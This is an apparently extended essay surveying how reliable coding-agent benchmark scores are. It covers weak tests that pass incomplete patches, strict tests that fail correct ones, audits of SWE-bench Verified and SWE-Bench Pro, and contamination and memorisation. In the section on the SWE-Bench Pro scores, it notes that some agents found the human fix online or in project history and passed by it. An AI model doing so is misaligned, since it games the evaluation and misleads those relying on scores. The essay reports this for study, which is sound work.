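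Yao and colleagues ran code to audit individual attempts on five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. For each passing attempt, an agent lists what the task text requires, looks for requirements the attempt may have missed, and writes tests for them. It keeps only tests that the reference solution passes and the attempt fails. A second agent then reads the task text and discards tests for anything the text doesn't require. If the text only implies a requirement and most models miss it, Yao and colleagues treat that as a flaw in the text and don't reject the attempt. Of 4,487 passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests.

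In one of these attempts, the task was to make the music server Navidrome record the image files for each album, which required a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch found the images but never created the column, so the server couldn't record them. The attempt passed because the only test that counted checked whether a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. The tests ran just 6.7% of the lines the patch added.

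The studies' estimates differ considerably:

| Study | Passing work checked | Method | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches, SWE-bench Verified | all tests by the project's developers | 7.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 attempts, SWE-bench Verified | new tests for each attempt | 7.6% |
| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 patches, SWE-bench Verified | new tests for each task | 15.2% to 19.8% |
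| Yao and colleagues | 751 attempts, SWE-Bench Pro | new tests for each attempt | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,848 attempts, DeepSWE | new tests for each attempt | 43.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack may have found fewer errors than SWE-ABS because it checked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or because it rejects fewer acceptable patches. The 43.5% figure for DeepSWE is surprising, since people wrote that benchmark's tests specifically for grading agents. But TestJack rejects an attempt that misses even one requirement, and a task with many requirements offers more chances to miss one, so the figure includes work that may be largely correct. Some of the rejections may also be wrong, because models wrote and reviewed TestJack's tests.

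### Passes reached by luck

An agent can also reach a passing patch through a poor process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified by comparing each agent's searches, edits and tests with those in other successful attempts at the same task. It called 122 of the attempts (10.7%) "Lucky Passes", for example because the agent kept trying similar edits until one worked, or never tested its patch. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

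The score behind the 10.7% depends mainly on the process, so the figure is not an estimate of how many patches were wrong. Sahoo and colleagues describe 15 of the Lucky Passes as valid solutions that took a different approach. They classify 41 others as incomplete fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests. Those 41 are 3.6% of all passing attempts, but the classification came from automatic measures of the process, not from new tests of the patches.

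A poor process can still matter when the patch works. An agent that succeeds by repeated guessing costs more to run and could do damage where actions can't be undone.

### Cures and their costs

The simplest way to catch more wrong patches is to run the project's full regression suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the 877 passing patches failed. This requires no new tests, but it takes more computing time, and someone has to remove tests that fail at random. A full suite would have caught the Navidrome patch, which fails the project's existing storage tests. However, older tests often can't show whether a new feature works.

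Comparing a patch with the reference program can reveal errors that no existing test covers. The main drawback is that people have to judge the differences in behaviour, because not all of them are errors.

Adversarial tests target plausible mistakes. SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for SWE-bench Verified, plus the work of inspecting all 500 tasks by hand. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents look for gaps in the tests by trying every very small input and by writing their own wrong solutions.

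TestJack is more expensive because it audits each attempt separately. Its reported costs imply about $9 per passing attempt on three of the benchmarks. A cheaper version audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72% of the errors that the full audit found, at 15% of the cost, but the full audit supported only about half of the cheaper version's rejections. A fair ranking requires grading all agents with the same added tests, which means regrading their old patches.

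Property-based tests replace a few fixed examples with a rule that must hold for every valid input. A program generates many inputs and checks the rule on each. This would help with one SWE-Bench Pro task, in which the website Open Library has to move readers' notes from one book record to another and count the notes it can't move because of a conflict. The original test contains only one conflict, so a patch that always reports a count of one passes. A property-based test would create different numbers of conflicts and check that the reported count matches each time.

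Generating the inputs is easy, but it can be difficult to find a rule that is strict enough to catch mistakes and still holds for every acceptable solution. For a task such as redesigning a web page, there may be no such rule that a program can check.

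## How often do hidden tests fail correct work?

At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and about a quarter of those in SWE-Bench Pro, have faults that can make correct work fail. The share of correct patches that actually fail is harder to measure, but a generous estimate for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified is one in eight.

### How a correct patch fails

A programmer who writes tests for a fix has already seen the fix, so the tests can depend on anything in it. In the SWE-bench task pylint-dev__pylint-4551, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. In the issue, a user gives a short example and asks for `a : String` to appear in the diagram. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, and the new tests import it by name. If an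 agent gives its helper another name, or puts the same logic in an existing function, the diagram is right but Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

In sympy__sympy-18199, the hidden tests cover three issues, but the agent receives the text of only one. That text describes a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves equations of the form x^n = a mod p. The function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The human programmer fixed all three issues in one change, which also made the function work when p is not a prime number. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

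OpenAI first called these two kinds of test "narrow" and "wide", then renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The new names make the remedy clearer, since adding the missing requirements to the description would make the SymPy task fair without changing its tests.

Some strict tests are harder to notice. In django-16667, a date field on a web form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue calls for a fix to the crash but doesn't specify what the field should return, while the test requires exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. As *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* points out, a patch that returned the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

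Correct work can also fail because of the grading program. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that listed a whole test file among their fail-to-pass tests, so one unstable test elsewhere in the file could make a correct patch fail. In other tasks, the test program started up to 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed with a message that no tests had run.

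### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

It is easy to misread this as 59.4% of the benchmark. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model found difficult, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The figure corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500:

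| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 16% is a minimum for the whole set because the audit's reviewers didn't check the other 362 tasks. Those tasks probably have fewer such faults, since o3 solved them reliably, but a model can pass an unfair test by choosing the name the test requires.

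The best score at the time was 80.9%, and no agent could score above 83.6% if the 82 tasks were impossible. But agents can solve some faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, in one case using details it had memorized from Django's release notes.

Human screening had evidently missed many tests that reject valid solutions. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, partly to remove such tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) relied on that screening. METR assumed that a project's maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the automatic tests, and called this assumption fairly reasonable. If some of those patches were good enough to merge, METR's estimates of how much of agents' work maintainers would accept are somewhat too low.

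### Loosening the tests

Reading a hidden test can show that it could reject correct work, but not how many correct patches it has rejected. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* went beyond reading by loosening suspicious tests and regrading old patches.

Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and new tests, then decided whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer who had not seen the tests would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks already judged faulty or sound from earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

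The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks flagged for questionable tests and 88% of the others. At those rates, a typical submission in this group failed about 81 flagged tasks and 46 others, so almost two-thirds of its failures were on flagged tasks.

The regrading used 2,186 patches that had passed all regression tests but failed at least one fail-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests of each flagged task to remove requirements that the description left open. The edited tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference solution and the patches that had previously solved the task. Of the failed patches, 61% passed the edited tests.

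Some of the patches passed simply because the new tests were weaker. In a comparison, the model had to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the inspected patches were incomplete. In another comparison, the model did not see the judges' remarks and could leave tests alone. It loosened the tests of 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the 79 comparison tasks. The separation is sharp, but the model was also one of the two judges and may have been repeating its earlier judgments.

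If every patch that passed the loosened tests was correct, each of the top 30 submissions solved 33 to 60 more tasks than its score shows, a difference of up to 12 percentage points. This is the study's upper bound, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. For example, one loosened test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. But the bound covers only the flagged tasks, and the judges may have missed others.

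### How models scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a second audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had agents investigate each flagged task inside its code base, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4%) and the engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%), which OpenAI summarises as about 30%.

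In one broken task, an agent has to write a table of contents as text. The description specifies the exact spacing, with one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

The 30% includes tasks whose tests are too weak and pass incomplete work, as well as tasks whose faults can fail correct work. The agent-assisted review found that weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Removing those tasks leaves about 170 and 180 respectively, assuming that each count of broken tasks includes them. Both reviews therefore found faults that can fail correct work in about a quarter of the benchmark. Neither looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over.

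A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. This is possible for several reasons:

- A weak test makes a task easier to pass.
- An agent can satisfy a strict test by following the project's conventions and arriving at the same name or value as the human programmer.
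- A model may remember the human fix from its training data.
- Some agents found the fix online or in the project's version history.

An agent can therefore score high even when many tasks are broken, but its score is then hard to interpret. When a task has an unstated requirement, a pass may reflect good guessing or memory as much as programming skill.

### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve published another audit of SWE-Bench Pro when it released its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten agent configurations three times on every task, for 900 trials per benchmark. A judge model then decided whether each patch really solved the task.

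| Disagreement between tests and judge | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed work that the judge called wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests failed work that the judge called correct | 24% | 1.1% |

The 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all trials, though news reports mistakenly describe the 24% as the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected. VentureBeat also gives the overall share of wrong verdicts as 32%, and *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, a commentary on the audit, gives the disagreement rates as 33% and 1.4%. These totals match the sums of the two rows. If 8.5% were a share of wrong work and 24% a share of correct work, the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

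The tests therefore reject more than 24% of correct work. Suppose half of the SWE-Bench Pro trials passed the tests. Of every 100 trials, 41.5 would be correct and pass, and 24 would be correct and fail. The tests would then reject 24 of 65.5 correct patches, or 37%. The other 34.5 patches would be wrong, and the tests would pass 8.5 of them, or 25%.

These figures are uncertain. Ten similar agents making three attempts each at the same task often fail for the same reason, so the sample is closer to 30 independent cases than to 900. In the worst case, the margin of error on the 24% is about 15 points either way. According to the commentary, nobody had checked the judge model against independent human verdicts. Such models can be lenient, as in Li's experiment, and a lenient judge would count many correct rejections as test errors.

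On DeepSWE, the same judge almost never accepted work that the tests had failed, so it can't have been lenient everywhere. But Datacurve had already run agents on the DeepSWE tasks, used a model to find cases where the tests might be wrong, and had people correct the tests, so close agreement between a model and the tests was to be expected.

DeepSWE sensibly addresses the main cause of false fails, which is tests that depend on how the code is organised. People wrote its 113 tasks and reference solutions from scratch for 91 open-source projects. They also wrote the tests by hand to check behaviour that a user of the code could observe, so an agent can organise its code differently from the reference solution. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, by contrast, the tests referred to a private helper function called `parseRpmQfLine`. An agent that put the same logic directly where it was needed failed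 because its code had no function of that name.

The descriptions in DeepSWE average 2,158 characters and the reference solutions add 668 lines, compared with 4,614 characters and 120 lines in SWE-Bench Pro. Models' scores are also much further apart on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 70% at launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, solved none of the tasks. A harder benchmark can spread scores out regardless of how good its tests are, so the wider spread does not show that DeepSWE's grading is more accurate.

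Datacurve had an interest in finding that its competitor's tests were poor and its own were good. It published its data and the agents' transcripts, which allowed Yao and colleagues to check DeepSWE independently with TestJack. The passing attempts they rejected made up 20% of the 6,236 published trials they considered, compared with Datacurve's figure of 0.3%. TestJack is strict, but the difference is far too large to accept the 0.3% without question. TestJack examined only passing attempts, so it can't check the 1.1%. Epoch AI also publishes DeepSWE scores, but takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard.

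### Fixing the description or the test

A benchmark author can deal with an unfair test by loosening it, adding the missing requirement to the task description, or dropping the task.

Dan and colleagues used the second and third remedies to produce a new version of SWE-Bench Pro. They work at Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, and at Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. In 141 of those 480 faulty tasks, the main fault was an unstated requirement. In one task, for the security scanner vuls, two agents reported an application as `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, but the test required `Sample`. The repaired instructions specify that `.app` has to be removed.

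The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of the tasks the only specific change was to the files that run the tests or read their results. Some of those changes corrected faults, and others mainly made grading faster or more stable.

To check for unfair tests, after one engineer had edited a flagged task's instructions, the project had a second engineer write a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that at least one person could meet every requirement without the reference solution, though another engineer might still have made a different reasonable choice and failed.

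Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks, failing only four, so any remaining unfair tests can have lowered its score very little. The score doesn't show whether the tests are strict enough. It doesn't show how much the repairs raised scores either, because the new version also removed tasks and blocked internet access.

Another repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, began with 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty. Its makers revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow, and checked the revisions by running models on them. This takes less work than reviewing every task, but it misses faults that no one has reported. The two judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* also flagged 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks outside those 75.

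Adding information to a description has its own cost. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) argues that a benchmark has to avoid making agents guess arbitrary names without giving them part of the solution. The study proposes revealing only the new names that connect the code with its tests:

(names defined in the new code and used in the new tests) ∪ (names defined in the new tests and used in the new code)

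No other new name can cause a failure just by being different. The agent learns what kind of thing each name refers to, where it belongs and, if it is a function, how to call it. In a SWE-Bench Pro task about language settings, for example, the agent learns that a function called `get_best_parsable_locale` belongs in a certain file. A fuller hint, written by a model that had seen the human fix, also includes the system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. That hint is 13 times as long and gives away much of the work.

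On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the short method revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for the study's imitation of the benchmark's own hints. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with the short list and 92 to 95 with three longer lists. The extra names apparently helped this model little, and the differences could easily be due to chance because each result comes from a single run.

The method deals only with names, so it would not help with the `"0-0-0"` in the Django task, or with an unstated order or error message. But unstated names are common enough to matter on their own. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of tasks for training agents, lists them among the recurring faults in its tasks and adds the expected names to the task descriptions. In training, a false fail teaches the agent that a correct solution was wrong.

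### What both errors do to a score

False passes raise a score and false fails lower it, so the two can partly cancel. Let *s* be the share of attempts that are truly correct, *a* the share of wrong work that passes, and *b* the share of correct work that fails. Then

observed score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an agent whose work is correct 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. Other true rates give these scores:

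| True rate | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 100% | 80% |

Weak agents look better than they are, strong agents look worse, and the score is right only at a true rate of a ÷ (a + b), here one third. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the differences between agents:

observed score = a + s(1 − a − b)

The measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. In this example the factor is 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many runs as it would with perfect tests.

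Most studies report the share of passing work that is wrong, but *a* is the share of wrong work that passes, so published figures need converting before they go into the formula. For the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified, about 74 of every 100 attempts passed. The lower estimate from SWE-ABS implies that 11 of those were wrong, and the loosened tests imply that up to 9 of the 26 failures were correct. Taking 9 gives 72 correct attempts and 28 wrong ones, so *a* is roughly 11 ÷ 28 = 39% and *b* is roughly 9 ÷ 72 = 12.5%.

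On these figures, the average score of 74% is close to the true rate of 72%, but measured differences between agents shrink by about half, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5. The exact reduction is doubtful because the estimates of both errors come largely from tests that models wrote or edited.

The formula also assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every agent, which is unlikely. Suppose one agent is correct 70% of the time but often organises its code in unusual ways, so strict tests reject 30% of its correct work. Another is correct 60% of the time but tends to use the same names as the human programmers, perhaps because it has seen their fixes, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct work. If *a* is 0.1 for both, the better agent scores 52% and the worse one 58%. Repeating the benchmark would not correct this ranking, because the same tests would reject the same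 kinds of solution every time.

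## What does a score mean once the tasks are public?

A high score on public tasks can come from memory, tuning or selective reporting as well as from ability. For recent models on SWE-bench Verified, familiarity with the tasks and their code seems to add roughly 4 to 14 percentage points. A difference of that size would reorder most leaderboards, though it is far too small to explain scores of 70% or 80%.

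Three processes can raise a score without a matching gain in ability:

- Solutions enter the training data, so the model has already seen the answers.
- Developers adjust a model or its scaffold until it does well on a benchmark they know.
- Developers make many attempts and report only the best result.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, list all three among the problems with published SWE-bench scores.

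Hiding the tests does not stop a model from passing them with a memorized fix. The human fix for each SWE-bench task passes the tests and is in the project's public history. A model can memorize it without training on the benchmark itself, because the repaired code usually stays in the project. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than half of the fixes still present in the projects' later code. Training a model on a recent copy of Django therefore exposes it to many of the fixes.

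### Questioning models about the tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given each task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests. Over 15 turns, it could rephrase its questions, change the other model's standing instructions, or write the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

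All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the username task, django__django-11099. It returned the new pattern ending in `\Z`, with the correct line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence about Django's login code. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and a short description of an Astropy task. It named the file and function and quoted a comment word for word.

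The Astropy example is weaker than the other two because the fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted. Those lines appear in older versions of Astropy, and an agent working on the task would see them anyway. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted how often models recalled details of the tasks. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human experts checked its replies for details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The first figure includes the names of files and functions, which someone who knows Django well could sometimes guess.

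Memory is most useful when a task has an unstated requirement. In one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. In its reasoning, the model described this parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django versions. OpenAI gives the reasoning for only this task, so some of the other 30 passes may have been good guesses.

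### What recall proves

If a model can reproduce a patch from an identifier alone, its training data almost certainly contained the patch. This does not prove that the model needed it to solve the task. The username issue contains a working fix, so a capable model could solve that task without having seen the patch.

Exposure to a fix during training does not guarantee that an agent will solve the task. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading agents failed, even though the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them, the agents had looked for the bug in the wrong place.

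The opposite test, which checks whether an agent's patch resembles the human one, is also unreliable. Two programmers can write the same one-line fix independently, and a model can remember the idea of a fix but write it differently. In *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, 44 of 204 passing patches shared no line with the original fix. Those 44 are less likely to have been copied from memory, but the model may still have remembered the cause of the bug. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which compared agents' patches with the reference in the same way, acknowledges that finding no near-copies does not prove there was no contamination.

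### Finding files without seeing the code

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked two Claude models which files a fix would change. In one setting, the models received only the text of the issue, and in the other they also received a list of the project's file paths. They never saw any code. For comparison, the researchers used 500 issues from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs in popular projects, and 159 from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent issues. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

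| Issues | Named every changed file (issue text only) | Named at least one (issue text only) | Named at least one (with file paths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues stress the first column, where Claude did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. That comparison exaggerates the difference. Claude often named one of the right BeetleBox files but missed others, so BeetleBox fixes evidently tend to change more files. The second column gives a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still large.

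The third column makes it less certain that the model had memorised the tasks. Once Claude had the file paths, it did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to come from knowing which files exist in projects such as Django, which it could have learned from the projects' code without ever seeing the tasks.

### How much familiarity adds to a score

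Chen and colleagues tried to make the tasks unfamiliar while otherwise keeping them the same. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed the projects' files, functions and classes. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. A translator restored the original names in the agent's commands, so the same tests could grade the result.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the decline. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

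Strange names could make code harder to understand even for a model that had memorised nothing. To check this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 19 either way. The control is sensible but weak, because if the score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

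Wu and colleagues instead removed the suspect tasks. They tested whether a project was in a model's training data by asking the model to complete rare words in the project's code. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. This left 174 of the 500 tasks for most of the leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the others in the top ten lost up to about 8 percentage points.

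The loss was greater on harder tasks. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, all ten agents lost at least a fifth of their original rate. This estimate is rough because only 21 to 25 of these tasks remained after the removal. The remaining tasks may also differ in other ways, because developers later removed or rewrote the code that fixed them.

Contamination mattered less for newer models. Removing the suspect tasks cut the resolution rate by 42.5% of its original value for a model from 2023, and by 5.2% for one from 2025. OpenAI's statement that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks can still be true. Memorization may add little to the total score but determine whether a model solves the last few tasks, where a reasonable reading of the issue is not enough to pass.

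A company with private code should expect a lower success rate than the benchmark suggests, because an agent's familiarity with well-known projects doesn't help with that code. That familiarity does help someone who works on one of those projects.

### Tuning to known tasks

An agent's developer can also write knowledge of the tasks directly into the scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, consider this a more serious problem for agent benchmarks than contaminated training data. Most of these benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table could in principle solve every task.

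Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in WebArena. To open a user's profile on the benchmark's copy of Reddit, for instance, STeP added `/user/` and the user's name to the web address. This works only until the site changes the format of its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse the developers of cheating, because the developers set out to build procedures for tasks known in advance. But someone choosing a web agent for other sites would learn little from the score.

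The remedy is held-out data, meaning test material that developers can't use while building the agent. This is different from a hidden test. SWE-bench hides the tests while the agent works, but its tasks are public, so a developer can try a scaffold on them as often as desired. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what the developer has seen:

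| What the agent is meant to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one fixed kind of problem, such as school mathematics | more problems of that kind | 1 of 1 |
| Do one job as conditions change, such as booking flights | changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Do any job in one field, such as web browsing | whole jobs | 1 of 8 |
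| Work in many fields | whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks in this 2024 survey met the standard.

### The best of many attempts

In one form of selective reporting, a team may run the whole benchmark several times and publish the best run. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average. Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times and found that many of the reported scores were higher than all five reruns. By chance, this should happen about one time in six.

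The other form is to present pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, as if it were pass@1. In Badertdinov and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a pass@1 of 39.7% and a pass@5 of 57.4%.

### Three ways to get fresh tasks

Each way of replacing exposed tasks has a cost:

| Remedy | Examples | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model | LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench | careful checking by hand, and a fixed set for comparing models over time |
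| Private code | Real-SWE | checking by outsiders |
| Tasks written from scratch | DeepSWE | a cheap supply of tasks that somebody really needed done |

LiveCodeBench dates its short programming problems so that a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training. SWE-rebench does the same for GitHub issues, using a program to collect them and a model to work out how to install each project. Its leaderboard flags any result that includes issues older than the model's release. A task therefore counts as fresh only for models released before it appeared.

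Automatic collection lets in more faulty tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were fair, and it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. Faulty tasks make scores on new issues hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 21.3% of the issues from March and April 2025, about half its rate on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but so may unclear issues, unfair tests or harder tasks.

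Real-SWE, from the company Specific Labs, uses code licensed from businesses. In one task, the agent must correct the tax on a company's invoices, following different rules for different sellers and querying an outside tax service. According to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted ten tasks eight times, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8%.

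With only ten tasks, the 38.8% is a rough estimate of how Fable 5.1 would do on other tasks of this kind. The margin of error is between 11 and 30 points either way, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Running each task eight times reduces the effect of luck within a task, but we still can't tell whether these ten are typical. The low scores also don't measure how much contamination inflates results on public benchmarks, because those benchmarks test different work.

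Specific Labs argues that even well-designed tasks from experts are not the work that engineers in real companies need done. This is a fair objection to writing tasks from scratch, but such tasks have no existing human fix for a model to have memorised. After finding many faults in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Once someone publishes the solutions to these tasks, models can memorise those too.

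To test a model that runs on its maker's servers, Specific Labs has to send the private code there, so the benchmark stays secret only if model makers do not train on that code.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Nobody outside Specific Labs can check whether the tests in Real-SWE reject correct work. Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified and says an agent can reasonably discover every requirement, but readers can't verify this claim. Internal benchmarks in model announcements have the same problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.

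Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It should contain:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
- requirements that the tests enforce but the description omits
- what the makers did to prevent leaks
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

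Ganhotra would apply the same rule to internal benchmarks. Some of this information already exists. Anthropic's screening for Claude Opus 4.7 flagged possible memorisation in three versions of SWE-bench, and OpenAI judged each task it audited. OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't remove the faulty tasks and recompute old scores.

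An audit trail would help readers most with public benchmarks, where they can check it against the tasks. With a private set, they would have to rely on the maker's account of its own work. A review by someone independent, with access to the tasks and tests, would be more convincing, and the reviewer could publish the findings without releasing the code.

### When the best agents tie

Even an uncontaminated benchmark stops being useful for ranking once the best agents score alike. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated by their measure. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items, too few to rule out a benefit.

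The usual response is to replace easy tasks with harder ones, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 partly did. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that much of the problem lies in reducing each run to a pass or a fail. In September 2026, the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, but the benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. Yet even together, the ten had solved only 91% of the tasks.

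A pass also conceals how good the work was. Terminal-Bench 2.0's query-optimize task measures how fast the agent's database query runs, but only to check whether it is under a limit. Dong and colleagues would turn such measurements into a score. If *J* is the agent's result, *B* a baseline and *R* the reference solution's result, then a valid run scores

s = min(3, max(0, log(J ÷ B) ÷ log(R ÷ B)))

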